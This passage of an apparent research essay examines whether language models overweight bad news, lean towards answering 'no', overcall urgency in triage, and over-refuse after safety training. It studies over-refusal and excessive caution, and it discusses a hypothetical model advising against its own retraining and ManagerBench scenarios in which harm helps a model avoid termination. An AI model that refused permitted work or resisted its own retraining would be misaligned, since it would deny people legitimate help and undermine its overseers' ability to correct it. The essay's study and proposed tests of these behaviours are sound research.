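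The 26.2 points measure how strongly the model relied on the supplied number, not confirmation bias. Testing for confirmation bias would require supplying a high or low prior and then showing worsening or improving evidence, and neither experiment did both. Comparing the groups in the headroom analysis can't provide this test, because the patients with low priors also had different vital signs.

### Bad news may deserve more weight

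*Implicit Negativity Bias Leads to Greater Loss Aversion and Learning during Decision-Making* cites a review that found that negativity bias, though widely assumed, does not always appear. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* argues that the general principle is too loosely defined for any evidence to support it. Studies of negativity bias measure attention, memory, motivation and belief, and people may show the bias in one of these without showing it in the others. For example, a person might remember an insult for years without giving it too much weight as evidence.

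Some of the extra weight given to bad news may also be correct. Suppose 20% of patients who will soon need ventilation are breathing very fast, compared with 2% of other patients. Fast breathing then favours ventilation by 10 to 1, while its absence counts against ventilation by only 1.2 to 1, so a doctor would be wrong to react equally to both.

Research on how people judge one another supports this explanation. In *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov found that people give more weight to behaviour they consider rare. Because most people behave decently and few are brilliant, bad behaviour reveals more about morality, while good performance reveals more about ability. A general negativity bias would give bad information more weight in both cases. In *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias*, Unkelbach, Koch and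 Alves (2021) argue that bad information can dominate because it is rarer and more varied, even if people process good and bad information in the same way.

A language model could learn such differences from its training text. If so, Qwen3-8B's response to worsening might be partly justified in medicine and be a bias only when the model responds the same way on subjects where good and bad news are equally informative.

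### Training text and safety training

The training text might also contain too many warnings. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) gave 202 Americans statements that presented the same fact as either a hazard or a benefit. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the truth of the hazard versions at 4.74 on average and the benefit versions at 4.34. The researchers' explanation is that ignoring a real danger usually does more harm than taking a needless precaution. They also found that hazards outnumber benefits in urban legends. A model trained on human writing could pick up the same imbalance.

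Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, found signs of this in ChatGPT-3. They had it summarise a story, then summarise its own summary, and so on for three steps. In one story, a woman flying to Australia was moved to business class but sat near a man with a nasty cold. The summaries kept more of the bad events than the good ones and mostly interpreted ambiguous details as negative. When ChatGPT-3 summarised a product report, it kept warnings of injury better than other complaints. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these preferences to the training text, though they did not test this by changing the text.

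More recent experiments often find the opposite. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed social media posts through a chain of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Angry, anxious and disgusted posts all became less negative. At the end of the chain, 96% of the anxious posts still read as mainly anxious. After the model prepared them for a human reader, only 27% did, and most of the rest had become hopeful. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries of news interviews shifted in both directions, while the most common shift in product reviews was from positive to neutral.

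Summaries show which content a model keeps, but not how much weight it gives that content as evidence, although the two can interact. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries usually made news less negative, but that when one was more frightening than its source, the usual reason was a condensed claim or weakened hedging. A model that turned "may have leaked data" into "leaked data" and then judged the company from its own summary would overestimate the risk, even if it weighed the summary correctly.

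Another result counts against a general negativity bias, which should lead a model to rate losses as more intense than equal gains. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine models how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money, and eight rated gains as more intense. However, the difference mostly disappeared when two of the models rated many amounts together, and rating feelings is not the same as updating on evidence.

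Safety training is the third candidate, because it might lead a model to overestimate risks as well as act on smaller ones. There is little evidence for this so far. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) compared two models with versions that had no instruction training and found no clear difference in how positive their texts became. Marks and Vollberg found the stronger response to gains in a model that also had no instruction training. Neither experiment involved danger or isolated the effect of safety training, so repeating the intensive-care test on one model before and after safety training would be much more informative.

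### The same pattern in news about AI companies

If a model gave bad news too much weight in every subject, it could seem to favour its maker even when the news about each company was balanced. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that a company will suffer a serious data breach within a year. It then reads one reassuring report and one worrying report, each with a strength of 3 to 1. The reports should cancel out, but a model that gives bad news one and a half times its proper weight ends at 30.2%. After four such pairs, it reaches 69.2%.

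The model therefore rates the company with more coverage as more dangerous. If a prompt contains two reports about the model's maker and eight about a rival, the model will rate its maker as much safer, which will look like loyalty. If the counts are reversed, the same model will seem unusually harsh toward its maker.

A model without any bias can produce a similar result if the experimenter misjudges the strength of the evidence. Suppose careful companies pass 99% of security audits and careless ones pass 90%. A pass favours "careful" by only 1.1 to 1, while a failure favours "careless" by 10 to 1, so it takes about 24 passes to outweigh one failure. An experimenter who treated a pass and a failure as equally strong evidence would think the model had over-reacted to the failure. If most of the failures in the experiment were rivals' failures, the model would appear hostile to rivals.

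The subject of the news matters for the same reason. A report that the maker has solved a famous problem is strong evidence of ability, and a report that a rival has hidden a fault is strong evidence of dishonesty. A fair judge should react strongly to both the good news and the bad, even though both reactions happen to favour the maker.

Relying on earlier estimates could add to the effect. Suppose an assistant has recorded a 10% risk for its maker and a 90% risk for a rival, and both numbers are in the prompt when it reads the same ambiguous report about each company. If it relied on those numbers as much as Qwen3-8B did, its new estimates would differ by about 26 points. An observer who saw only the report and the new estimates might conclude that the assistant had interpreted the evidence in its maker's favour.

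## Negative labels and the answer "no"

Giving bad news too much weight changes what a model concludes. A model can also answer negatively without having reached a negative conclusion, because the form of the question favours a negative category or the word "no". If the question is about the model's own work, the answer can look like self-defence or self-criticism, depending on the wording.

### Ratings and categories

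In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, judge the tone of 213 news headlines while playing survey respondents with assigned backgrounds. In one version of the task, the models rated each headline from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive), and the researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as positive. In the other versions, the models chose between two categories.

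| Form of the answer | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Letters K and L, one meaning positive and the other negative | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

Using letters as answers separates a preference for negative meaning from a preference for a particular word. The model never had to say "no", and K meant positive in half of the trials and negative in the other half, so a preference for either letter would cancel out. The fall from 39.9% to 24.6% must therefore have a cause other than a preference for a word or letter, such as a stricter standard for calling a headline positive when there are only two categories.

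The last row shows a bias toward the word "no". When asked whether a headline was negative, the models mostly said "no", so more headlines counted as positive than in the ratings. A bias toward negative meaning alone should have made them readily say "yes".

The size of each bias is harder to determine. If the bias towards "no" were equally strong in both questions, the average of their results should match the result with letters, but it is 41.3%, which is close to the ratings and far above 24.6%. Lu and colleagues found a significant bias towards "no", relative to the letters, only when the question was about negativity.

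A second experiment gives better evidence that categories matter even without the word "no". The models supported 74.5% of 210 statements about social and political values when they answered on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 60.7% when they answered yes or no. With digits in place of words, support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did. The models were probably not just imitating survey respondents, since people tend to favor "yes" on such questions.

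### "No" when the model lacks the answer

Song and colleagues investigated when the bias toward answering "no" is strongest. They first sorted questions by whether each of four models' knowledge of the answer was correct, wrong or missing. They then gave the models the same questions in two forms, one calling for yes or no and the other for a choice between two specific answers, neither of which was "no".

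For each form, they calculated Δ, the model's accuracy when the right answer was negative minus its accuracy when the right answer was positive. The bias score is half the difference between the two forms:

$$\text{bias towards “no”} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes/no}} - \Delta_{\text{two answers}}\right).$$

When GPT-4o lacked the relevant knowledge, Δ was 0.271 for yes-or-no questions and −0.156 for questions with two specific answers, which gives a score of 0.21. When it knew the answer, the score was 0.05. The next table gives the models' scores for questions they lacked the knowledge to answer, averaged over seven datasets.

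| Model | Standard prompt | With an "I don't know" option | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Three of the four models therefore used "no" partly as a substitute for "I don't know". Offering that option removed most of their bias, but it also replaced some correct answers. On questions to which it knew the answer, Qwen abandoned 60% of its correct "no" answers when it could decline to answer, compared with 7% for GPT-4o.

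Step-by-step reasoning raised the score in three models, though not always by producing more "no" answers. In GPT-4o and Mistral, the negative lean on yes-or-no questions grew. In Qwen, Δ on those questions fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.79, but the score still rose because reasoning removed the negative lean from the other form of the question.

One of GPT-4o's mistakes suggests that reasoning can lead a model to a wrong "no" by treating a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Without reasoning first, GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the author of a certain novel had attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned first, it named the author, noted that it knew of no widely available information about his attendance, and answered "no".

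A model checking its own answer may be in the same position. When it is uncertain, it may deny that the answer was wrong because it cannot find a mistake, and also deny that the answer was correct because it cannot confirm it.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a similar inconsistency in advice. They compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes four studies. The first gave the models and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good. The second tested logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas with 474 new participants, and the third used everyday problems from a Reddit forum.

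Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. An adviser might be asked "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call?" A consistent adviser should say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that reversing the Reddit questions this way produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" in people, and gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

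The models also preferred inaction. When helping others required a change of course, the models chose to help about half the time, much as people did. When helping only required carrying on as before, the models chose to help 99.25% of the time, while people still did so about half the time. Reversing the question separates this bias from the preference for "no". An adviser who favours inaction says "no" to leaving the call and "yes" to staying, whereas one who favours the word "no" gives that answer to both questions.

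A preference for answering "no" and a preference for inaction could both look like self-preservation. If an operator asks "Should we replace this model?", both favour keeping it. If the question is "Should we keep this model?", a preference for "no" favours replacing it, but a preference for inaction still favours keeping it. To distinguish a preference for inaction from self-interest, the experimenter also has to change the default, for example by saying that the replacement will go ahead tonight unless someone cancels it. A judge who prefers inaction should then let the replacement proceed.

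The fourth study looked for the source of the biases. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both, while the original pretrained model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning models to behave as good chatbots can introduce these biases. This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but the comparison covers only one model family and does not show whether safety training or another part of the fine-tuning was responsible.

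*RBCorr* (2026), by contrast, reports a moderate lean towards "no" in every model it tested on yes-or-no questions. Versions trained to follow instructions generally gave more even answers than their base versions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

### One judgement, two questions

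Suppose a model would judge 70% of its answers correct if the question's wording had no influence, but a bias toward "no" lowers its rate of "yes" by 10 points on any question. When asked "Was your answer correct?", it answers "yes" 60% of the time and seems too self-critical. When asked "Did your answer contain an error?", it answers "yes" 20% of the time instead of 30%, so it appears to consider 80% of its answers correct, which looks like self-defence.

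The table compares this model with one that favours itself by 10 points and one that does both.

| Tendency | "Was your answer correct?": yes | "Did your answer contain an error?": yes | Average judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Prefers "no" | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Favours itself | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Both | 70% | 10% | 80% |

With the question about errors alone, an experimenter could not tell the second model from the third. With the question about correctness alone, the last model would look unbiased, because its preference for "no" hides its preference for itself. The average over both wordings gives the right answer in every row:

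$$\text{judged correct} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{yes}\mid\text{correct?}) + 1 - P(\text{yes}\mid\text{error?})\right].$$

In the first term a preference for "no" makes the model look worse, and in the second it makes the model look better by the same amount. The same two rates also measure the preference itself:

$$\text{lean towards “yes”} = P(\text{yes}\mid\text{correct?}) + P(\text{yes}\mid\text{error?}) - 1.$$

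A consistent model scores zero, because its two rates of "yes" add up to 100%. The model biased toward "no" scores −20 points, twice the shift on each question. Huang and Zhang (2026) use this measure in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* for paired questions about whether an action was wrong or acceptable.

The formula also changes how to interpret an earlier result. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts. Its published counts do not support its conclusion that the models lean towards "no" in English whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. When GPT-4o chose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", it picked the first for 2,129 of 3,394 questions and the second for 1,265. If it were consistent, it would say "no" 1,265 times when asked whether it agrees with the first option, and 2,129 times when asked whether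 it disagrees. It said "no" 1,977 times when asked whether it agrees, which is more than expected, and 1,476 times when asked whether it disagrees, which is fewer than expected.

GPT-4o rejected the first option more often under both wordings, which suggests a lean towards negative meaning, though the order of the options in the original question could explain part of the difference. Braun compared both counts of "no" with 1,265, so the second count looked like an excess when it was a shortfall. By the formula above, GPT-4o leaned towards "no" by only about 2 points, and the other four models leaned towards "yes" by 20 to 30. Some of that lean may come from models misreading the double negative in a "no" to "Do you disagree?"

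### When reversing the question is not enough

Averaging works only if both rates of "yes" can fall by the full amount. Suppose a model would judge 95% of its answers correct, and a preference for "no" should again lower each rate by 10 points. Its "yes" rate for correctness falls from 95% to 85%, but its "yes" rate for errors can fall only from 5% to zero. The two questions then suggest that it judges 85% and 100% of its answers correct. The average is 92.5%, so the model still looks slightly self-critical. An experimenter can reduce this problem by including answers the model is unsure about.

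Measuring a model's preference before the evidence arrives is not enough either, because the preference can change when someone challenges the model. Huang and Zhang had eleven recent models judge short moral stories and then respond to a user who objected, and compared the results with replays that left out the objection. Without the objection, no model leaned more than 6.6 points towards "yes" or "no". The largest shift was in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which moved 26.4 points towards "no" when the user was certain of the opposite view. In some cases, the lean moved towards "yes" instead.

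If an experiment uses only one wording, half of such a shift ends up in its result. If criticism of a model's own answer had the same effect, the model would admit an error 13.2 points less often for this reason alone. It would seem to resist the criticism even if its answers without criticism had shown no preference for "no".

The order of the options needs the same treatment. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) measured the gap between paired questions on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a gap of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. Reasoning reduced the total gap by 0.70, unlike in the older models that Song and colleagues tested.

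The question still needs to be reversed when letters replace "yes" and "no". GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no preference for either word, but when the options had neutral letters, it favoured the letter that affirmed the question, with a strength of 0.42. Another approach is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. When Huang tried this, judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

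Some negative answers persist when the wording changes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a certain tool was wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the models they could reliably measure, most said "yes" less often than they should have, which looks like reluctance to act. The researchers then asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four models, a preference for the word "no" explained most of the apparent reluctance. The other twelve remained reluctant to act even after the researchers removed the effect of that preference.

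## Emergency triage and caution about harm

A model that stays cautious when the wording changes may be overestimating the danger, or it may be acting on a danger it considers unlikely. Medical triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care, is a good setting for telling these explanations apart. An experimenter can ask the model for both a probability and a recommendation, then compare them with doctors' judgements.

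### The threshold for acting

Missing an emergency is usually worse than sending someone to hospital for nothing. Let an unnecessary referral cost 1 and a missed emergency cost *c*, the cost ratio. If the probability of an emergency is *p*, keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of *pc*, and referring the patient has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is the better choice when 1 − *p* is less than *pc*, which rearranges to

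$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

If a missed emergency is as bad as a wasted visit, a patient should be referred when the chance of an emergency is above 50%. That threshold falls to 16.7% if a missed emergency is 5 times as bad, 9.1% if it is 10 times as bad and 1% if it is 100 times as bad. A model that refers a patient at 15% may therefore have estimated the risk accurately, as long as it treats a missed emergency as at least 5.7 times as bad as a wasted visit.

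In odds, the rule is to refer when *p*/(1−*p*) exceeds 1/*c*. A judge who exaggerates the danger by multiplying the correct odds by *k* refers when

$$k\,\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1}{c}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1}{kc}.$$

Tripling the odds of danger therefore leads to the same decisions as tripling the cost ratio. For example, a patient with a 5% chance of an emergency should stay at home if the cost ratio is 10. One judge triples the odds, arrives at 13.6% and refers the patient. Another correctly puts the chance at 5% but uses a cost ratio of 30, which lowers the threshold to 3.2%, and also refers the patient. An experimenter can tell these judges apart only by asking for their probabilities and checking them against the truth.

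### Recovering a model's cost ratio

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for both probabilities and decisions. They tested each model at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations. The 1,248 cases came from an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In one case, a 58-year-old former smoker has passed red urine once that morning and now feels fine.

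In one conversation, each model gave the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate conversation, it decided whether the patient should go to the emergency department immediately. Yamin and colleagues then found the probability threshold that best reproduced each model's decisions and converted it into a cost ratio. For instance, a model that starts referring patients at 20% has a ratio of 80 to 20, or 4.

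When the prompt set no priorities, the models treated missed emergencies as the worse error, but how much worse varied widely by model and level of reasoning. A single threshold generally accounted for 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

The researchers also stated cost ratios in the prompt, ranging from treating an unnecessary visit as 100 times worse than a missed emergency to the reverse. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned first followed these instructions closely over most of the range. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted. The Claude models moved in the right direction, but less than instructed. When a model follows a stated ratio, its default caution is at least partly a priority that an operator can change.

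Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, sent only about 48% of clear emergencies to hospital and needlessly referred about 10% of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this failure to how the service weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary visits. GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered the service, ranked the patients well. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. The other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies by default and raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases.

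However, a model can rank patients well and still misjudge how much danger they are in. A model that tripled every patient's odds would still put the patients in the right order. The evidence about ranking is also limited. The 64 emergencies in the main comparison come from only four patient descriptions, each of which appears in 16 versions that vary details such as race and sex.

Interpreting a recovered cost ratio requires knowing how accurate the model's stated probabilities are. A model that states 5% for patients whose real risk is 30%, and refers anyone above 9.1%, has a recovered ratio of 10. That ratio suggests great concern about missed emergencies, yet the model sends these patients home. A model that states 40% when the real risk is 10%, and refers anyone above 33%, has a ratio of only 2 but will seem very cautious to an observer.

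Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often emergencies occurred. The direction of the error can depend on what counts as an emergency. In the main comparison, 11% of the cases were emergencies. The full set also includes cases where doctors were unsure between the emergency department and an appointment within two days, and counting these as emergencies raises the share to 51%. A model whose estimates averaged 30% on both sets would seem to overestimate the risk in the first and underestimate it in the second.

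The wording of the decision question could also have shifted the recovered ratios. "Yes" always meant going to the emergency department, so a model that prefers to answer "no" would seem to have a higher threshold than it does.

### Mild cases and missed emergencies

Other triage studies tested more kinds of cases but did not ask for probabilities. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. Every chatbot erred towards too much urgency on average, and 763 of the 786 errors were in that direction.

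| Correct level of care | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Routine or self-care | 53.8% | not possible |
| Assessment within a week | 80.4% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 47.6% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | not possible | 5.5% |

The chatbots still missed 23 of 415 emergencies. In each case they recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours, often after noticing that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe. They justified the delay by citing the absence of a standard warning sign, such as active suicidal intent.

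Clinicians also disagreed with one another, especially about the two middle levels, so some mismatches are not clearly chatbot errors. But the excess urgency remained when the researchers used the clinicians' ratings as the standard.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ordered the cases similarly and differed mainly in where they set the boundaries between urgency levels. Shifting a chatbot's labels by a fixed rule, for example by reading its "within 48 hours" as "within a week", improved accuracy without missing more emergencies. The researchers describe this as a problem with thresholds, meaning the boundaries between levels, but a chatbot that exaggerated every patient's danger would need the same correction. The result shows that the excess urgency is systematic, but not whether the chatbots overestimated the danger or recommended urgent care too readily for the danger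 they saw.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of asking about the same patients. Twelve models first chose one of four levels of urgency and then, separately, answered in ordinary conversation. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged which level each conversational answer conveyed. The table gives error rates for four of the twelve models on 527 cases with a clear correct level.

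| Model | Too urgent: label | Too urgent: conversation | Not urgent enough: label | Not urgent enough: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 2.5% | 15.4% | 35.7% |

About half of the cases were emergencies, which a model cannot label too urgently, so these percentages understate how often the models were too cautious on the other cases. On those, Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels were too urgent about 36% of the time.

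In conversation, all 12 models were less likely to overstate the urgency and more likely to understate it. When a model's two answers disagreed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time on average. In an emergency, the reply might first suggest calling the doctor and mention the emergency department only later. A fixed overestimate of danger would not produce this change, since the patients were the same. The format probably affected how the models turned a judgement into advice, but it may also have affected the judgement itself.

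Llama 3.3 70B often labeled patients as too urgent and often as not urgent enough. A low threshold for urgency cannot fully explain this, because lowering the threshold should increase the first kind of error and reduce the second. The model is also bad at distinguishing more urgent patients from less urgent ones.

Two further studies suggest that AI models are often, but not always, cautious when giving medical advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most models escalated care unnecessarily more often than physicians did. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which used cases from Nigerian primary care, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to escalate, while Llama 3.1 8B told 77 of 100 emergency patients to seek care that day instead of immediately.

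### What safety training changes

Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that training on risk might have made the chatbots cautious, or that the training text might contain too many stories of people getting worse. Comparing finished products can't establish the cause, because the products differ in many ways at once. *aiXamine* (2026) concludes from such comparisons that training after pretraining largely determines how a model balances safety against usefulness. Some of the models it compares have the same base, which helps, but their later training still differed in more than its attention to safety. Changing one model's training and measuring the effect gives better evidence.

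That evidence is strong for refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) gave two Llama 3 chat models extra safety training on jailbreaks (prompts that use role-play or similar tricks to obtain harmful answers), each paired with a safe response. Afterwards, the larger model refused 32% to 36% of plain harmless requests, up from 4.5%, and the smaller one refused 44% to 55%, up from 5.1%. Refusals changed by at most one percentage point in control versions trained on the same number of ordinary prompts, so the increase came from the safety examples and not from further training in general.

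The mix of training examples also affects over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. When Gupta and colleagues alternated the jailbreaks with harmless requests written in the same style, refusals of plain harmless requests fell to between 14% and 19%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) also found that over-refusal depends on which harmless examples the training includes. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), over-refusal appears early in training, when a small Qwen model's probability of refusing a normal request reached about 10%. Safety training can therefore cause over-refusal, but a one-sided set of examples makes it much worse.

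A model might refuse a harmless request because it classifies the request as harmful, or refuse even though it represents the request internally as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish these cases in three older open models. They recorded each model's internal activity at the end of the user's request and again after the formatting that follows it. When a model refused a harmless request, its activity resembled that for other harmless requests at the first point, but that for refused harmful requests at the second.

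Zhao and colleagues then altered the activity directly while asking the models whether harmless requests could cause harm. The models tended to answer that they could when the activity was pushed in the direction associated with harmfulness, but generally not when it was pushed in the direction associated with refusal. Over-refusal in these models therefore looks more like a fault in the decision to refuse than an inflated estimate of danger. But the finding concerns whether a request is harmful, and a model could handle the probability of a medical emergency differently.

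The effect of training on risk preferences is less clear. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave a questionnaire on financial risk to two pretrained models and their instruction-trained versions. Risk tolerance scores fell from 27.8 to 25.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 26.9 to 22.7 for Qwen2.5 7B, but all four scores count as average on the questionnaire's scale. Instruction training also teaches much besides safety. For example, the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 seemed to introduce a preference for "no".

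In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) found a much larger effect. They trained an early Mistral model on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. The resulting model described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its answers, whereas the original mostly described itself as risk-neutral. It also put less money into a risky investment, and telling it to seek risk did not easily reverse this.

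One of their tests comes closer to measuring an estimate. The models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and gave a score predicting future investment. Training on harmlessness alone lowered the average score from the original model's 0.124 to 0.050, and training on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty together lowered it to 0.001. Training on helpfulness or honesty alone also lowered the scores, so the effect was not specific to safety. The training could have made the model pessimistic, but the model trained on all three qualities also stopped making useful forecasts, so its low average doesn't necessarily mean it was exaggerating danger.

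*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training models on written principles about risk shifted their risk attitudes far more than its baseline methods did. That training was meant to change risk attitudes, so the result doesn't show how ordinary safety training might affect them unintentionally.

The larger updates after worsening vital signs in the intensive-care test do not help either, because they came from one model at one stage of training. A direct test would apply Yamin and colleagues' method to the models that Gupta and colleagues trained. If safety training inflates estimates of danger, the safety-trained models should state higher probabilities than the control version. If it only lowers the threshold for referral, they should state the same probabilities but refer more patients.

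### When caution is justified

Doctors often accept false alarms so that they miss fewer emergencies. Yamin and colleagues point out that hospital rules for suspected strokes and sepsis allow many false alarms for this reason. If 1,000 people each have a 15% chance of an emergency, referring them all causes about 850 unnecessary visits, while keeping them all at home misses about 150 emergencies. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, those misses are as bad as 1,500 unnecessary visits, so referral is better. A chatbot that sees a single message and cannot examine the patient has good reason to be careful.

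At a risk of 2%, referring everyone does more harm than good. It causes 980 unnecessary visits to catch 20 emergencies, which together count for only as much as 200 unnecessary visits. The right ratio also depends on the place, since an unnecessary visit does more harm when the emergency department is crowded or several hours away. And if a chatbot sends nearly everyone to hospital, people may start to ignore it, even when it is right.

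Caution can also harm the person asking. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about remote risks can reinforce the fears of people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may then check their symptoms repeatedly, seek needless tests or avoid clinics for fear of infection. The argument is plausible, but the paper's test only illustrates it. The researchers put 21 questions to three chatbots, and one author labelled the answers. A second rater labelled a sample and agreed only moderately with the first. The researchers deliberately looked only for excessive caution, so the test cannot show whether less cautious chatbots would help more people than they harmed.

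Outside medicine, excessive caution can remove information that people need. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found that a model sometimes left crucial details of an offence out of court summaries. A version altered to suppress refusals kept those details, but it also raised the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 14.5% to 55.5%, so removing the caution altogether would be a poor remedy.

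### A model that warns against its own retraining

The same distinction applies to the earlier example, in which a deployed model reads a warning that retraining might weaken a safeguard and advises its operator against it. Suppose that risk is 10% when the evidence is weighed correctly. The operator considers a weakened safeguard four times as bad as needlessly cancelling the retraining, so the model should advise against retraining only if the risk exceeds 20%, and in this case it should advise going ahead.

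A model could wrongly advise against the proposal by tripling the odds of danger, which raises its estimate to 25%, or by estimating the risk correctly but objecting to anything above 5%. Self-interest could produce either error, but only when the model's own future is at stake. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the operator also asks about the same proposal for another system.

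| Explanation | Own retraining: stated risk | Own retraining: advice | Other system: stated risk | Other system: advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated danger | 25% | cancel | 25% | cancel |
| Low threshold | 10% | cancel | 10% | cancel |
| Self-interest affects the estimate | 25% | cancel | 10% | go ahead |
| Self-interest affects the threshold | 10% | cancel | 10% | go ahead |

The model gives the operator the same advice about its own retraining in every row. Asking about the other system shows whether self-interest is involved, and asking for the probability shows whether the problem is in the estimate or the threshold. A model in the last row favours itself, but it weighs the evidence correctly, so its updating has no self-serving asymmetry.

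A fair comparison gives both systems the same evidence, the same stakes and equally firm prior estimates. The experimenter should also ask the model for its probability before it reads the warning, since a later estimate of 25% could reflect a high prior and not an overreaction. As in the triage experiment, the model should give its probability and its advice in separate conversations. Otherwise it might choose a probability that fits the advice it has already given.

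Another check is to state the cost ratio in the prompt. A model whose default threshold is too low should change its advice once it learns that the threshold is 20%, while a model that puts the risk at 25% should still object. This check would be less informative for the Claude models in the triage experiment because they only partly followed stated ratios.

The explanations diverge further when the danger comes from leaving the model as it is rather than from changing it. Suppose the evidence puts that risk at 30%, perhaps because the current version leaks data, and the operator wants to retrain if the risk exceeds 20%. A model that triples the odds of danger estimates the risk at 56.3% and recommends its own retraining. A model with an accurate estimate and a low threshold also recommends retraining. A self-interested model that divides the odds by three estimates the risk at 12.5% and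 advises against retraining.

In one experiment, caution about harm often conflicted with a model's apparent interest. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) had models play managers who could meet a goal only by causing harm. Meeting the goal often benefited the model too, for instance by helping it avoid termination. In a control set, the only harm was to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the option that met the goal in 12.9% of these control scenarios, GPT-5 in 41.5% to 44.1%, depending on its level of reasoning, and GPT-4o in 97.3%.

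Overestimating the danger probably doesn't explain most of this caution. When asked which option was more harmful to people, the cautious models rated the control scenarios close to neutral. The damage itself may still have made them cautious.

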